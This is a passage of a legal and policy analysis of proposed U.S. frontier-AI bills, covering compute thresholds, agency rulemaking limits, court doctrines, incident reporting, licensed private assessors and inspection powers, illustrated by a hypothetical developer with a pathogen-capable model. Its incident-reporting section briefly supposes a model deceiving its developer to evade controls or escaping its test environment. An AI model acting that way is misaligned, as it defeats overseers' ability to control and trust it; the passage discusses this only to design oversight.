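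The method's weakness is that computing is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Suppose the amount needed for a model like Quillon's halves every year. If Quillon used 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, a rival could match it with 10^26 in 2027 and half of that in 2028. Because the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, even the 2027 model would fall outside it. A company that had trained nothing larger would not need a framework or have to report incidents. The Commerce Secretary also could not issue it emergency orders, which apply only to frontier developers.

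Distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger model's answers, makes this more likely. The bill counts the computing used to originally train a model and later modify it, but does not clearly count the computing used to train the larger model.

Section 3(f), under which the Under Secretary can raise the threshold but not lower it, requires the official to set it at the level that best captures the models presenting catastrophic risk, which would be impossible if the right level were below 10^26. (The section also cites lettered subsections of the definitions, which have only numbered paragraphs. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but the sponsors should fix it.)

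Other policymakers have tried several ways to cover models that fall below a main compute threshold. Biden's order set a second threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed, also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below that level because of its capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the Commission can also amend the thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient.

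The Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, also starts from 10^26. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes that figure as deliberately high, to exclude routine commercial systems. A new definition could be broader or narrower, but it would need a joint resolution of Congress. A joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the president, as a bill does, so this is little different from having Congress amend the law itself.

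The one-way rule prevents the agency from lowering the threshold to extend its authority to companies that never expected regulation. Thresholds have also proved too low in the past. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its speed, ordinary machines soon passed the mark, and the Clinton administration had to keep raising it to protect American manufacturers. Section 3(f) would let the Under Secretary correct that kind of error. But for catastrophic risk, setting the threshold too high matters more. Congress could address that error while still limiting the agency's discretion by letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold only for models that tests show to have a dangerous capability listed in the statute.

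### What the rules may require

Section 3 gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue rules on minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of private assessors, and the criteria for when a change to a model or framework is large enough to trigger new duties. The Under Secretary may also set reporting formats and standards for redactions. The bill grants a general power to make other necessary rules only for the licensing system. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan rightly calls the authority "narrow." Trahan's unfinished rewrite would widen the bill's subject matter somewhat. Lau and colleagues report that it adds disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

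The framework rules must address at least the topics in section 4(a), such as how a developer assesses dangerous capabilities, decides on a release and protects its weights. But section 4(a) mostly requires a developer to describe how it does these things, and it refers to the developer's own risk thresholds. The Under Secretary could clearly require Quillon's framework to include a threshold for help with biological weapons, but it is less clear whether the Under Secretary could choose that threshold. Quillon would argue that Congress authorized minimum requirements for the framework document, not for the model. The government would probably have the better argument, because Congress would hardly need an agency to repeat a list already in the statute, but a court would have to decide.

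The bill also differs from its sponsors' description of it. According to Trahan's summary, frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements in section 3, but section 4(a) requires only that they satisfy its own list. The penalty of up to $1 million a day applies to violations of section 4, so a developer that satisfied the list but ignored the Under Secretary's rules could argue that it owed no penalty. Congress could fix this by adding "and the regulations issued under section 3(b)" to section 4(a).

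### When a risk counts as acceptable

Rules need a goal as well as a subject, and the closest thing to a goal in the FRONTIER Act is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." A developer meets this standard if its precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. The licensed assessors must apply the standard, but the bill does not expressly tie the framework rules to it.

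The standard could permit a great deal of risk. Suppose economists expect Quillon's model to produce $40 billion in benefits, and experts see a 10 percent chance that someone will use it in an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is 1,000 expected deaths. At about $13 million per death, close to the figure the Transportation Department uses to value lives saved by its safety rules, the expected harm is $13 billion. This is well below the benefits, so the model would pass. Even if a $50 million filter would remove nearly all of the danger, the definition would not clearly require Quillon to install it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

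The bill does not prescribe this arithmetic, and an assessor could give much more weight to a massacre than to the same number of separate deaths. But the definition compares total benefits with total risk. It would be more useful to compare the cost of each additional safeguard with the harm it would prevent. A standard requiring every safeguard whose cost is reasonable for the risk it removes would require the filter.

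Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves companies to weigh the costs and benefits, even though they have a strong incentive to release their models. The objection is slightly too strong for the largest developers, whose assessors must give their own opinion. But the developer may reject an assessor's advice, and the Commerce Department can stop a release only when a catastrophe is imminent.

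Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent assessors, likes the bill's single public standard because it avoids writing into law a testing method that might soon be out of date. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. A broad goal does stay useful longer than a list of tests, but someone with legal authority has to define what the goal requires in practice, and the bill never clearly gives that job to the Under Secretary.

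### How nuclear and aviation law word the grant

Section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is among the broadest grants of rulemaking power. It lets what is now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) govern the possession and use of nuclear materials by whatever standards it "may deem necessary or desirable" to protect health, reduce danger to life or property, or promote national security. Other paragraphs cover the design, location and operation of nuclear facilities, and any further rules needed to carry out the act. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the federal appeals court in Washington called the scheme "virtually unique" in how much it left to the agency. The court upheld a lenient use of that discretion, a rule that reactor builders need not protect against enemy attack.

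The aviation statute, section 44701 of title 49, is more specific. It requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote safe flight through minimum standards for the design, materials, construction and performance of aircraft. It also lists subjects such as inspections, reserve fuel and crews' maximum working hours. The list ends with a catch-all for other practices and procedures that the administrator "finds necessary for safety in air commerce." The administrator must also consider an airline's duty to operate with the highest possible degree of safety in the public interest.

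Both statutes let the agency regulate the dangerous activity directly. The NRC can require a reactor to have a backup cooling system, and the FAA can limit a pilot's hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would mainly regulate a document in which the developer describes its precautions. An AI equivalent of section 44701 would let an agency set minimum standards for the training, testing, security and deployment of frontier models. The agency could then prohibit developers from offering a model with Quillon's pathogen capability unless the model has filters that pass a specified test.

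Congress has some reason to be more cautious with AI. In 1954 the federal government knew more about reactors than any private company did, and aviation regulators can learn from a long record of crashes. A new AI office would have neither advantage. It could easily choose the wrong test, which every developer would then have to use. But a narrow grant of authority would not prevent that kind of mistake, because a bad requirement for frameworks would also bind every large developer. A broad grant with frequent reviews might work better than a narrow one that officials have to stretch.

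### What courts will accept

A developer can challenge a rule under the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing over its legislative power. Congress can still let an agency make rules if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* noted that some commentators expected the Court to tighten the test.

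In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court declined to tighten the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give to agencies. The case concerned the fees that telephone companies pay to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The challengers objected that Congress had set no limit on the amount. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, held that Congress need only make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The law told the Federal Communications Commission to raise a "sufficient" amount, which ruled out collecting much more or much less than the programs needed. The Court also allowed the commission to rely on a private company for calculations and billing because the commission kept the final say. That reasoning matters for a federal AI body that would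 rely on licensed assessors. Justice Gorsuch and two colleagues dissented and would have enforced the doctrine more strictly.

The FRONTIER Act would easily pass this test, and a grant as broad as section 44701 probably would too. A developer would usually do better to argue that the agency has claimed more power than Congress gave it.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly authorized it. A Supreme Court majority first used the doctrine's name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had read a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act, which allowed limits based on the "best system of emission reduction," as a power to shift electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables across the country. The Court held, six to three, that the phrase was too vague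 to support such a power.

Two Supreme Court decisions on federal COVID-19 vaccination rules, both issued on January 13, 2022, show how much the wording of a grant of power matters. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had told employers with at least 100 workers to require vaccination or regular testing, a rule that would have covered about 84 million people. The Court blocked it because OSHA's statute covers workplace hazards, and people could catch the virus anywhere. The health secretary had required vaccination for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take federal insurance money. The Court let this rule take effect, by five votes to four, because the statute let the secretary set conditions necessary for patients' health and safety.

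In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the February 2026 tariff case, the three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine refused to exempt emergency statutes from it. The other three in the majority reached the same result by ordinary statutory reading, so the doctrine did not have a majority. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that, because of the doctrine and other parts of administrative law, an agency will need new legislation before it can control the release of AI models. That conclusion is a serious problem for Jay Clayton's view that existing laws are enough.

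A statute that expressly covers frontier models would answer most of the objection under the major questions doctrine, but only for the powers it names. If the Under Secretary used the authority over frameworks to forbid the publication of model weights, developers would reply that a power over documents does not clearly include a power to ban a whole way of distributing software. A broad power can satisfy the doctrine if Congress grants it explicitly, for example in a sentence allowing the agency to restrict the release of weights.

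*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects smaller disputes about what a statute's words mean. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright* ended that practice, so judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. The Institute for Law & AI illustrates the change with a 2010 Energy Department rule that treated motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors." Manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower was not small. A court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today the judges would choose between the two readings themselves, and the department would be less likely to win.

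Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. The FRONTIER Act does this for "substantial modification," so the Under Secretary's criteria for that term would be fairly unlikely to be overturned in court, but the Act does not do it for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." If Quillon and the government disagreed over whether "anticipated benefits" included the company's own profits, a judge would decide without having to defer to either side.

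Courts still defer more to agencies on technical facts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that stored nuclear waste would release no radiation, reasoning that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science." Courts would probably defer similarly to a finding that an AI model can help a layperson grow a pathogen, if the agency explained its evidence.

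### A vague clause and a safer one

A member of Congress in a hurry might write this:

> The Under Secretary may issue such regulations as are appropriate to ensure that artificial intelligence is safe.

The clause looks powerful, but it would be weak in court. "Artificial intelligence" includes spam filters and chess programs. "Safe" could refer to pathogens, job losses or bad medical advice. Nothing in the clause clearly allows the agency to keep a product off the market, so a developer could raise the major questions doctrine against the first rule that did. A better version would be longer:

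> The Under Secretary shall by regulation establish minimum safeguards for frontier models to reduce catastrophic risk as far as feasible at reasonable cost. The regulations may prohibit a frontier developer from deploying a model, or releasing its weights, without those safeguards. The Under Secretary may by regulation define "feasible" and "reasonable cost," and may extend this section to a model below the computing threshold if testing shows that the model presents catastrophic risk. This section does not authorize regulation of any other kind of harm. A violation of a regulation under this section is a violation of this Act.

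The first sentence states the policy the Court looked for in *Consumers' Research*, and the limit to catastrophic risk sets the boundary. The second expressly grants the power developers would be most likely to challenge under *West Virginia*. The power to define terms addresses *Loper Bright*, and the last sentence prevents the gap left by section 4 of the FRONTIER Act. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2024) likewise advise in *Defining “Frontier AI”* that specific guidance on policy is less open to a nondelegation challenge than broad discretion.

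The longer clause also has drawbacks. Developers would argue over every estimate of "reasonable cost," and the agency would need economists as well as engineers. The reference to testing is useful only if someone has tested the smaller model, which may not happen if its developer has no duty to do so. No wording can guarantee that the agency would win before judges who are suspicious of agencies.

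### Getting a rule out in time

The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline leaves little time for notice and comment. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says that going from a proposed rule to a final one usually takes several months to several years. White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months, and the bill does not waive it. The Under Secretary would also have to hire a staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions.

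The Under Secretary may well miss the deadline for issuing rules, but the bill has a reasonable fallback. Large developers must publish frameworks that satisfy section 4(a) within a year of enactment, even if the Under Secretary has issued no rules. The final version of SB 1047 had a similar fallback, since its original computing threshold would have stayed in force until a state agency adopted a new one.

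Mark and Scher worry that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI even when everything goes well. The Administrative Procedure Act partly addresses this by letting an agency skip notice and comment if it has "good cause" to find the procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency can then issue an interim rule that takes effect at once and revise it after collecting comments. The Under Secretary could use this exception too, because the FRONTIER Act adopts the ordinary procedure.

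Courts read the exception narrowly, and an agency that only argues the process is slow will usually lose. The health secretary issued the vaccine rule as an interim rule, and the Supreme Court accepted the explanation that waiting for comments would have left patients exposed during the winter flu season. An Under Secretary could make a similar case after just learning of a new way to get pathogen instructions out of several companies' models, but probably not after merely missing the 180-day deadline.

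An AI safety regulator would find it harder than the Commerce Department does to issue rules without notice and comment. Lau and colleagues report that on November 16 the department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese AI companies that had been getting around the chip restrictions by renting time on chips in other countries. The department did not need good cause, because export-control law exempts it from notice and comment. An AI safety regulator would have no such exemption unless Congress wrote one.

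In 1970, Congress gave OSHA the power to issue an emergency standard when workers face a grave danger. The standard takes effect on publication, and the agency must issue a permanent one within six months. These standards have a poor record in court. When a federal appeals court reviewed OSHA's vaccine rule in November 2021, it counted ten emergency standards in the agency's history. Opponents had challenged six in court, and only one of those had survived. A similar power for frontier models would need a clearer trigger than "grave danger," such as a documented test result showing one of the capabilities listed in the statute.

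## The power to inspect and demand information

An agency cannot apply an emergency standard that depends on a test result if it never sees the result. Without the power to inspect developers, it will also write rules for outdated models, approve releases based on a summary, and go to court without enough evidence. In June, officials learned of the flaw in Claude Fable 5 from Amazon's chief executive, and none of them had a legal right to look for it.

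An agency can require routine reports and incident reports, demand documents and answers, rely on outside auditors, run its own tests, or station inspectors on site. These methods differ mainly in who decides what the agency sees. A company writing a report chooses what to include under the headings the law sets, while an on-site inspector can ask about things no report mentioned, such as a particular meeting.

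Two pending bills take nearly opposite approaches. The FRONTIER Act would rely on developers' own reports and private assessors. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would require developers to give material to the Energy Department and take part in its testing program.

| Method | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Risk Evaluation Act |
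|---|---|---|
| Routine reports | With each new model, plus regular summaries from large developers | None specified |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | None |
| Documents on demand | Only audit and assessment material | Anything necessary for the program |
| Outside audits | Every year for large developers, with licensed assessors for the very largest | Third-party assessments where feasible |
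| Government testing | None | Yes, classified |
| Government inspectors on site | None | None |

### Reports that developers write themselves

Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, every frontier developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new model. The report covers the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of risk assessments. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must send the Under Secretary the full version. Large developers must also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months.

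Large developers must also register, naming their main owners and three points of contact, and the Under Secretary publishes the list of those that have filed. A large developer without a current registration may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and owes $10,000 for each day that it does. The penalty is trivial for a company this size, but few would evade the requirement because registering is easy.

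The release report has a gap because it must describe risk assessments "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue," and developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework. Suppose Quillon, the invented company with the pathogen model, has almost no revenue and is in that tier. It could argue that because it has no framework, its report need not include the alarming test result. Leaving the result out might still violate the bill's ban on knowingly conveying a false impression on a required subject. Congress could prevent the argument by requiring developers to report every assessment of catastrophic risk, whatever prompted it.

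### Incidents and their clocks

The FRONTIER Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident: someone accesses or changes a model's weights without authorization, or steals them; a catastrophic risk causes actual harm; the developer loses control of a model; or, outside a test designed to provoke deception, a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred, even if its own investigation is unfinished. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

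Other regulators set shorter deadlines. A nuclear plant that declares an emergency must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour, and banks have 36 hours to report a serious computer failure. The FRONTIER Act requires the first report to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and a fast report is less useful if it contains little. The Under Secretary may require more information by regulation.

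Quillon's test result would not trigger the reporting deadline, because nobody stole the weights, nobody has died, and the model did what its testers asked. An engineer would call it a near miss, or at least a warning, and safety regulators learn a lot from such events. The definition also covers loss of control, even when nobody is injured, but the bill doesn't define that phrase. A model that gets out of its test environment for ten minutes probably qualifies, but a developer that didn't want to report it could argue that it never lost control because its staff were watching throughout.

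Rep. Trahan's unfinished rewrite would expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a separate House bill, would also have certain developers report to the Commerce Secretary.

Employees often know about an incident before any regulator does. The FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public, including a Quillon engineer, report one confidentially. But the bill doesn't stop Quillon from firing the engineer for it. California's SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, and a federal version would cost very little.

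The Under Secretary must review every incident report from a developer, but the bill authorizes no money to do so. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that an earlier draft of the bill authorized $100 million a year for the government's testing center. The introduced version omits that funding.

### Subpoenas and compelled answers

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. If a company refuses, the agency can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and courts usually do. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a subpoena is enforceable if it falls within the agency's authority, isn't too vague, and seeks reasonably relevant information. The agency doesn't need evidence of a violation first.

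The Federal Trade Commission can also order companies to answer written questions for a study. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions. The commission can use this power on frontier developers now, but its main concerns are competition and consumer protection, and a study can take years.

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power. Suppose the Under Secretary hears a rumor that a developer lost control of a model and did not report it. If the developer is in the top tier, the Under Secretary can order a special assessment. If it is smaller, the Under Secretary can only ask for information or persuade the attorney general to sue and look for evidence during the lawsuit, which is difficult without some evidence to begin with. Adding one sentence to the bill that gives the Under Secretary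 power to require documents and testimony would fix this.

### Handing over the model

The Risk Evaluation Act goes much further. Developers would have to give the Energy Secretary, on request, whatever the testing program needs, which may include a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day and could not deploy the model. The program would run classified tests in which teams attack a model's safeguards as skillfully as a serious adversary would. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* quotes a press release in which Senator Blumenthal said the bill would put "a federal entity" on the lookout for threats.

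Direct testing shows what a model actually does, which paperwork can't. But keeping a complete copy of a frontier model's weights in a government building gives foreign spies another place to try to steal one of the most valuable files in the world. The bill has no clause on trade secrets or on how the department must protect what it receives. The hackers behind the 2020 SolarWinds attack got into the Energy Department's business networks.

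Government testers rarely need to take the weights away. They can work on the developer's premises, or through a secure connection that gives them the model with its safeguards switched off, and keep only their results. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules for storing spent fuel, which FindLaw reproduces, require a license holder to perform the tests the commission considers necessary or let the commission perform them. An AI statute could use nearly the same wording and add that weights stay with the developer unless the Under Secretary explains in writing why testing there won't work.

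### Auditors and licensed assessors

The FRONTIER Act assigns most of the close inspection to private firms. Every large developer must have an outside auditor check each year whether it followed its own safety framework. The very largest, perhaps five companies, must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. King compares the audit to a professor glancing at an essay to see whether the student answered the question, and the IVO's work to judging whether the essay's argument is sound.

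The developer must give both timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It may require them to read sensitive material on its premises, and an IVO must disclose any serious limit on its access. The IVO reports at least every six months, sending the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so Quillon could not ask it to soften the final text before the government saw it. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to file a supplement. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

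The Under Secretary can demand the unredacted assessment and the material behind it, which is the closest the bill comes to a subpoena. The bill carelessly omits this subsection from its list of violations that carry a daily fine, so the attorney general could seek an injunction against a developer that refused, but not that fine.

#### Who chooses and pays

The developer chooses and pays its IVO. The bill forbids any payment for the annual audit that depends on the result, but it does not extend this ban to IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay evaluators listed in a Commerce Department registry as long as the result did not affect the payment, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* OpenAI's proposal is weaker because developers would hire their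 own auditors without government licensing, as Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* notes. Fathom promotes licensed assessors, so it has a stake in the comparison.

King expects competition to keep the assessors honest and good, since no developer would want one known for being "slow or incompetent." The pressure against incompetence is reassuring, but thorough assessors are often slow, and a company three weeks from a launch would have every reason to avoid them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the conflict of interest its main objection and proposes mandatory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own money at risk. That would help with ordinary harms, but the losses from a disaster that killed thousands of people could exceed any policy an insurer would write, and the insurer would have little reason to worry about losses above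 its limit.

Letting a company choose who inspects it is more dangerous than having it pay for the inspection. Banks pay fees that support many of their examiners, and nuclear plants cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. But in 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, switched its bank to a charter under a regulator with a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that regulator after the financial crisis.

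The best evidence on auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of having the regulator choose the auditors. Smokestack pollution is also much easier to measure than AI risk. Still, Congress could adopt the whole package for IVOs, and with only about five companies to cover, the Under Secretary could easily manage the assignments.

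#### How an assessor loses its license

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if its plan is misleading, if it departs from the plan badly enough to impair its work, if it loses its independence, or if its methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the license if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

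This sanction may be too severe to use. If only three firms can do the work, revoking one license could leave a developer without an assessor. The rule also encourages an IVO to list every conceivable weakness, since a warning on file protects it later, and officials may then struggle to find the important one. The license matters more because the bill shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

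States are trying the idea too. Connecticut has set up a pilot program with up to five IVOs, whose certification can help a company in court but does not make it immune, as AI Frontiers explains.

### When the deficiency is serious but not imminent

If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who can consider an emergency order. Most serious problems will not meet that standard. Suppose Quillon is now in the top tier, and on March 1 its IVO reports that a competent spy could steal the pathogen model's weights, though nobody appears to be trying.

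Quillon has until March 15 to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do. The IVO then has a week to reply with a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By March 31, Quillon must send the Under Secretary a report that includes the opinion and publish a redacted version of the assessment. Quillon can meet all these deadlines even if it writes that better security would cost too much and that it plans to change nothing. The IVO can call that response inadequate, and the Under Secretary can order another assessment, but it will presumably find the same problem.

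The bill does not expressly require Quillon to make the repair. The government could point to section 3(c)(4), which calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license," and to section 5's mention of "corrective action obligations." Quillon would reply that section 3(c) deals with overseeing IVOs, and that only an IVO has a license to lose. Quillon probably has the better argument. Public embarrassment might still lead it to make the repair, if the redactions leave enough detail about the problem.

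### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) require records, inspect licensed activities and issue subpoenas. NRC regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, require a plant to give on-site inspectors a rent-free private office. Inspectors who have shown identification and met safety rules must also get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees." Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

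The commission keeps two resident inspectors at each operating plant, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. There are about 55 plants, so it needs more than 100 resident inspectors. Specialists from regional offices also visit. An NRC employee told Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find," some of it significant.

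Resident inspectors can also miss serious damage. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the NRC had resident inspectors, discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor. A lining less than half an inch thick was holding in the pressure. The previous autumn, the NRC had considered ordering an early shutdown to look for cracks. It had the right to inspect the plant, but it relied on the operator's reassuring account of past inspections and let the plant run until February. Some of that account was false, and the operator later paid $28 million to resolve a criminal case.

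A statutory right of access does not guarantee that a regulator will use it. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its routine inspection hours by 38 percent, citing improved performance at the plants and a presidential order, though it kept its resident inspectors. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the commission, told Nilsen that political influence over the regulator endangers the whole country, and pointed to the cozy relations and "self-inspections" that preceded the Fukushima disaster. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a September letter asking whether the NRC has evaluated the combined effect of its many changes.

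Inspectors who spend years in one place can come to see things as the company does. The NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-028* (2026) raised the longest permitted posting at nuclear fuel facilities from seven years to ten, while adding guidance on staying objective. The problem would be worse for a regulator of AI developers, since a company might offer an inspector who impressed it a job at several times a federal salary.

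Placing two inspectors at each of the largest developers would take about ten people, which even a small office could afford. They would need different access from nuclear inspectors. Physical access to the building is of limited use when the important evidence is in training logs, test results and internal messages, and when a model can change within a week. The access that Anthropic has given METR's staff by agreement suggests that the arrangement is practical.

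### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks in good condition. Examiners can read any record and question officers under oath. Regulators station teams of examiners at the largest banks. In 2012 the main regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, but they failed to stop trades that lost the bank more than $6 billion.

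Banks can be candid with examiners partly because the law protects what they hand over. A bank that gives its regulator a confidential memo from its lawyers keeps the right to withhold it from everyone else. Neither AI bill has such a provision. Without one, Quillon's lawyers might advise its staff to write less down, which would leave an inspector with less to find.

Examiners can find problems at a company without getting them fixed in time, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank served technology companies, whose deposits mostly exceeded the federal insurance limit, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. In late 2021 Federal Reserve examiners issued six findings about how it managed the risk of a sudden withdrawal. In 2022 they criticized its board and its risk management, and in August they began drafting an agreement that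 would have committed the bank to fixing its problems. They had not finished it when depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, 2023. California closed the bank the next morning, when it still had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that examiners had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. They had the legal power to order fixes, but they kept gathering evidence and trying to agree among themselves until it was too late. An Under Secretary under the FRONTIER Act would be in a worse position, with a similar body of findings but no clear power to act on them before a catastrophe was imminent. The comparison is limited because examiners knew what a bank run looked like, whereas AI assessors will be less sure which findings matter, which makes some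 hesitation more forgivable.

### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses them entry, though they can get one without evidence that the employer broke a rule.

Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search, six to three, and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit them in time, place and scope well enough to substitute for a warrant.

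*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception for closely regulated industries harder to use. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck down the requirement, five to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they had to comply. It said it had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It held that hotels did not qualify, partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare.

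The case for calling frontier AI dangerous is stronger than it is for hotels, but frontier AI has almost no history of close regulation, so Congress should not make an inspection program depend on courts treating it as a closely regulated industry. *Patel* offers an easy alternative, in which the agency issues a subpoena, lets the company object quickly to a judge, and penalizes the company only if it loses and still refuses to comply. If officials suspect that Quillon will delete its logs before the hearing, the statute can require it to preserve them, much as the Court said police could guard a hotel register until the hearing. Congress could also give inspectors a quick way to get a warrant for surprise visits.

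The Fourth Amendment can apply even when the assessors are private. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules. It could also apply to an IVO that demands Quillon's records under a federal statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, Quillon could challenge the demand when the attorney general sued, but a fine of up to $1 million would accumulate each day it waited. Briefly pausing the fines while a judge considers a good-faith objection would make the provision much safer.

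### Compelled speech and trade secrets

A law that makes a company publish something also compels it to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are lenient about factual, uncontroversial disclosures that help customers understand what they are buying. They are stricter when a company has to give opinions on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined terms such as hate speech and extremism.

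A developer could try the same argument against the FRONTIER Act's public reports. Release dates and test scores are facts, but whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk" is closer to a contested judgment. The government would answer that the developer reports its own assessments of its own product and does not have to adopt anyone else's view. The government's position seems stronger, but the law is unsettled. Requiring confidential reports to an agency is easier to defend, because regulators could hardly function without them. Congress could therefore put the most sensitive judgments in the confidential report, keep the public one factual, and add a clause preserving the rest of the law if a court strikes down the public reporting requirement.

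An agency may demand information even if it is a trade secret, so trade secrecy is a weaker objection than developers sometimes suggest. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company's secret pesticide data was property, so the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data after promising confidentiality. But the company had no such claim over data it submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. A criminal statute punishes federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorization, and it would apply to the Energy Department's testers even though the Risk Evaluation Act does not mention it. The FRONTIER Act exempts IVO reports from public-records requests but not incident reports, so the Under Secretary might have to justify withholding those one request at a time.

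### How much power a private assessor can hold

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the majority of coal producers set wages and hours that bound the rest. Congress can still use private bodies if a government agency keeps control, as the Court confirmed in *Consumers' Research*.

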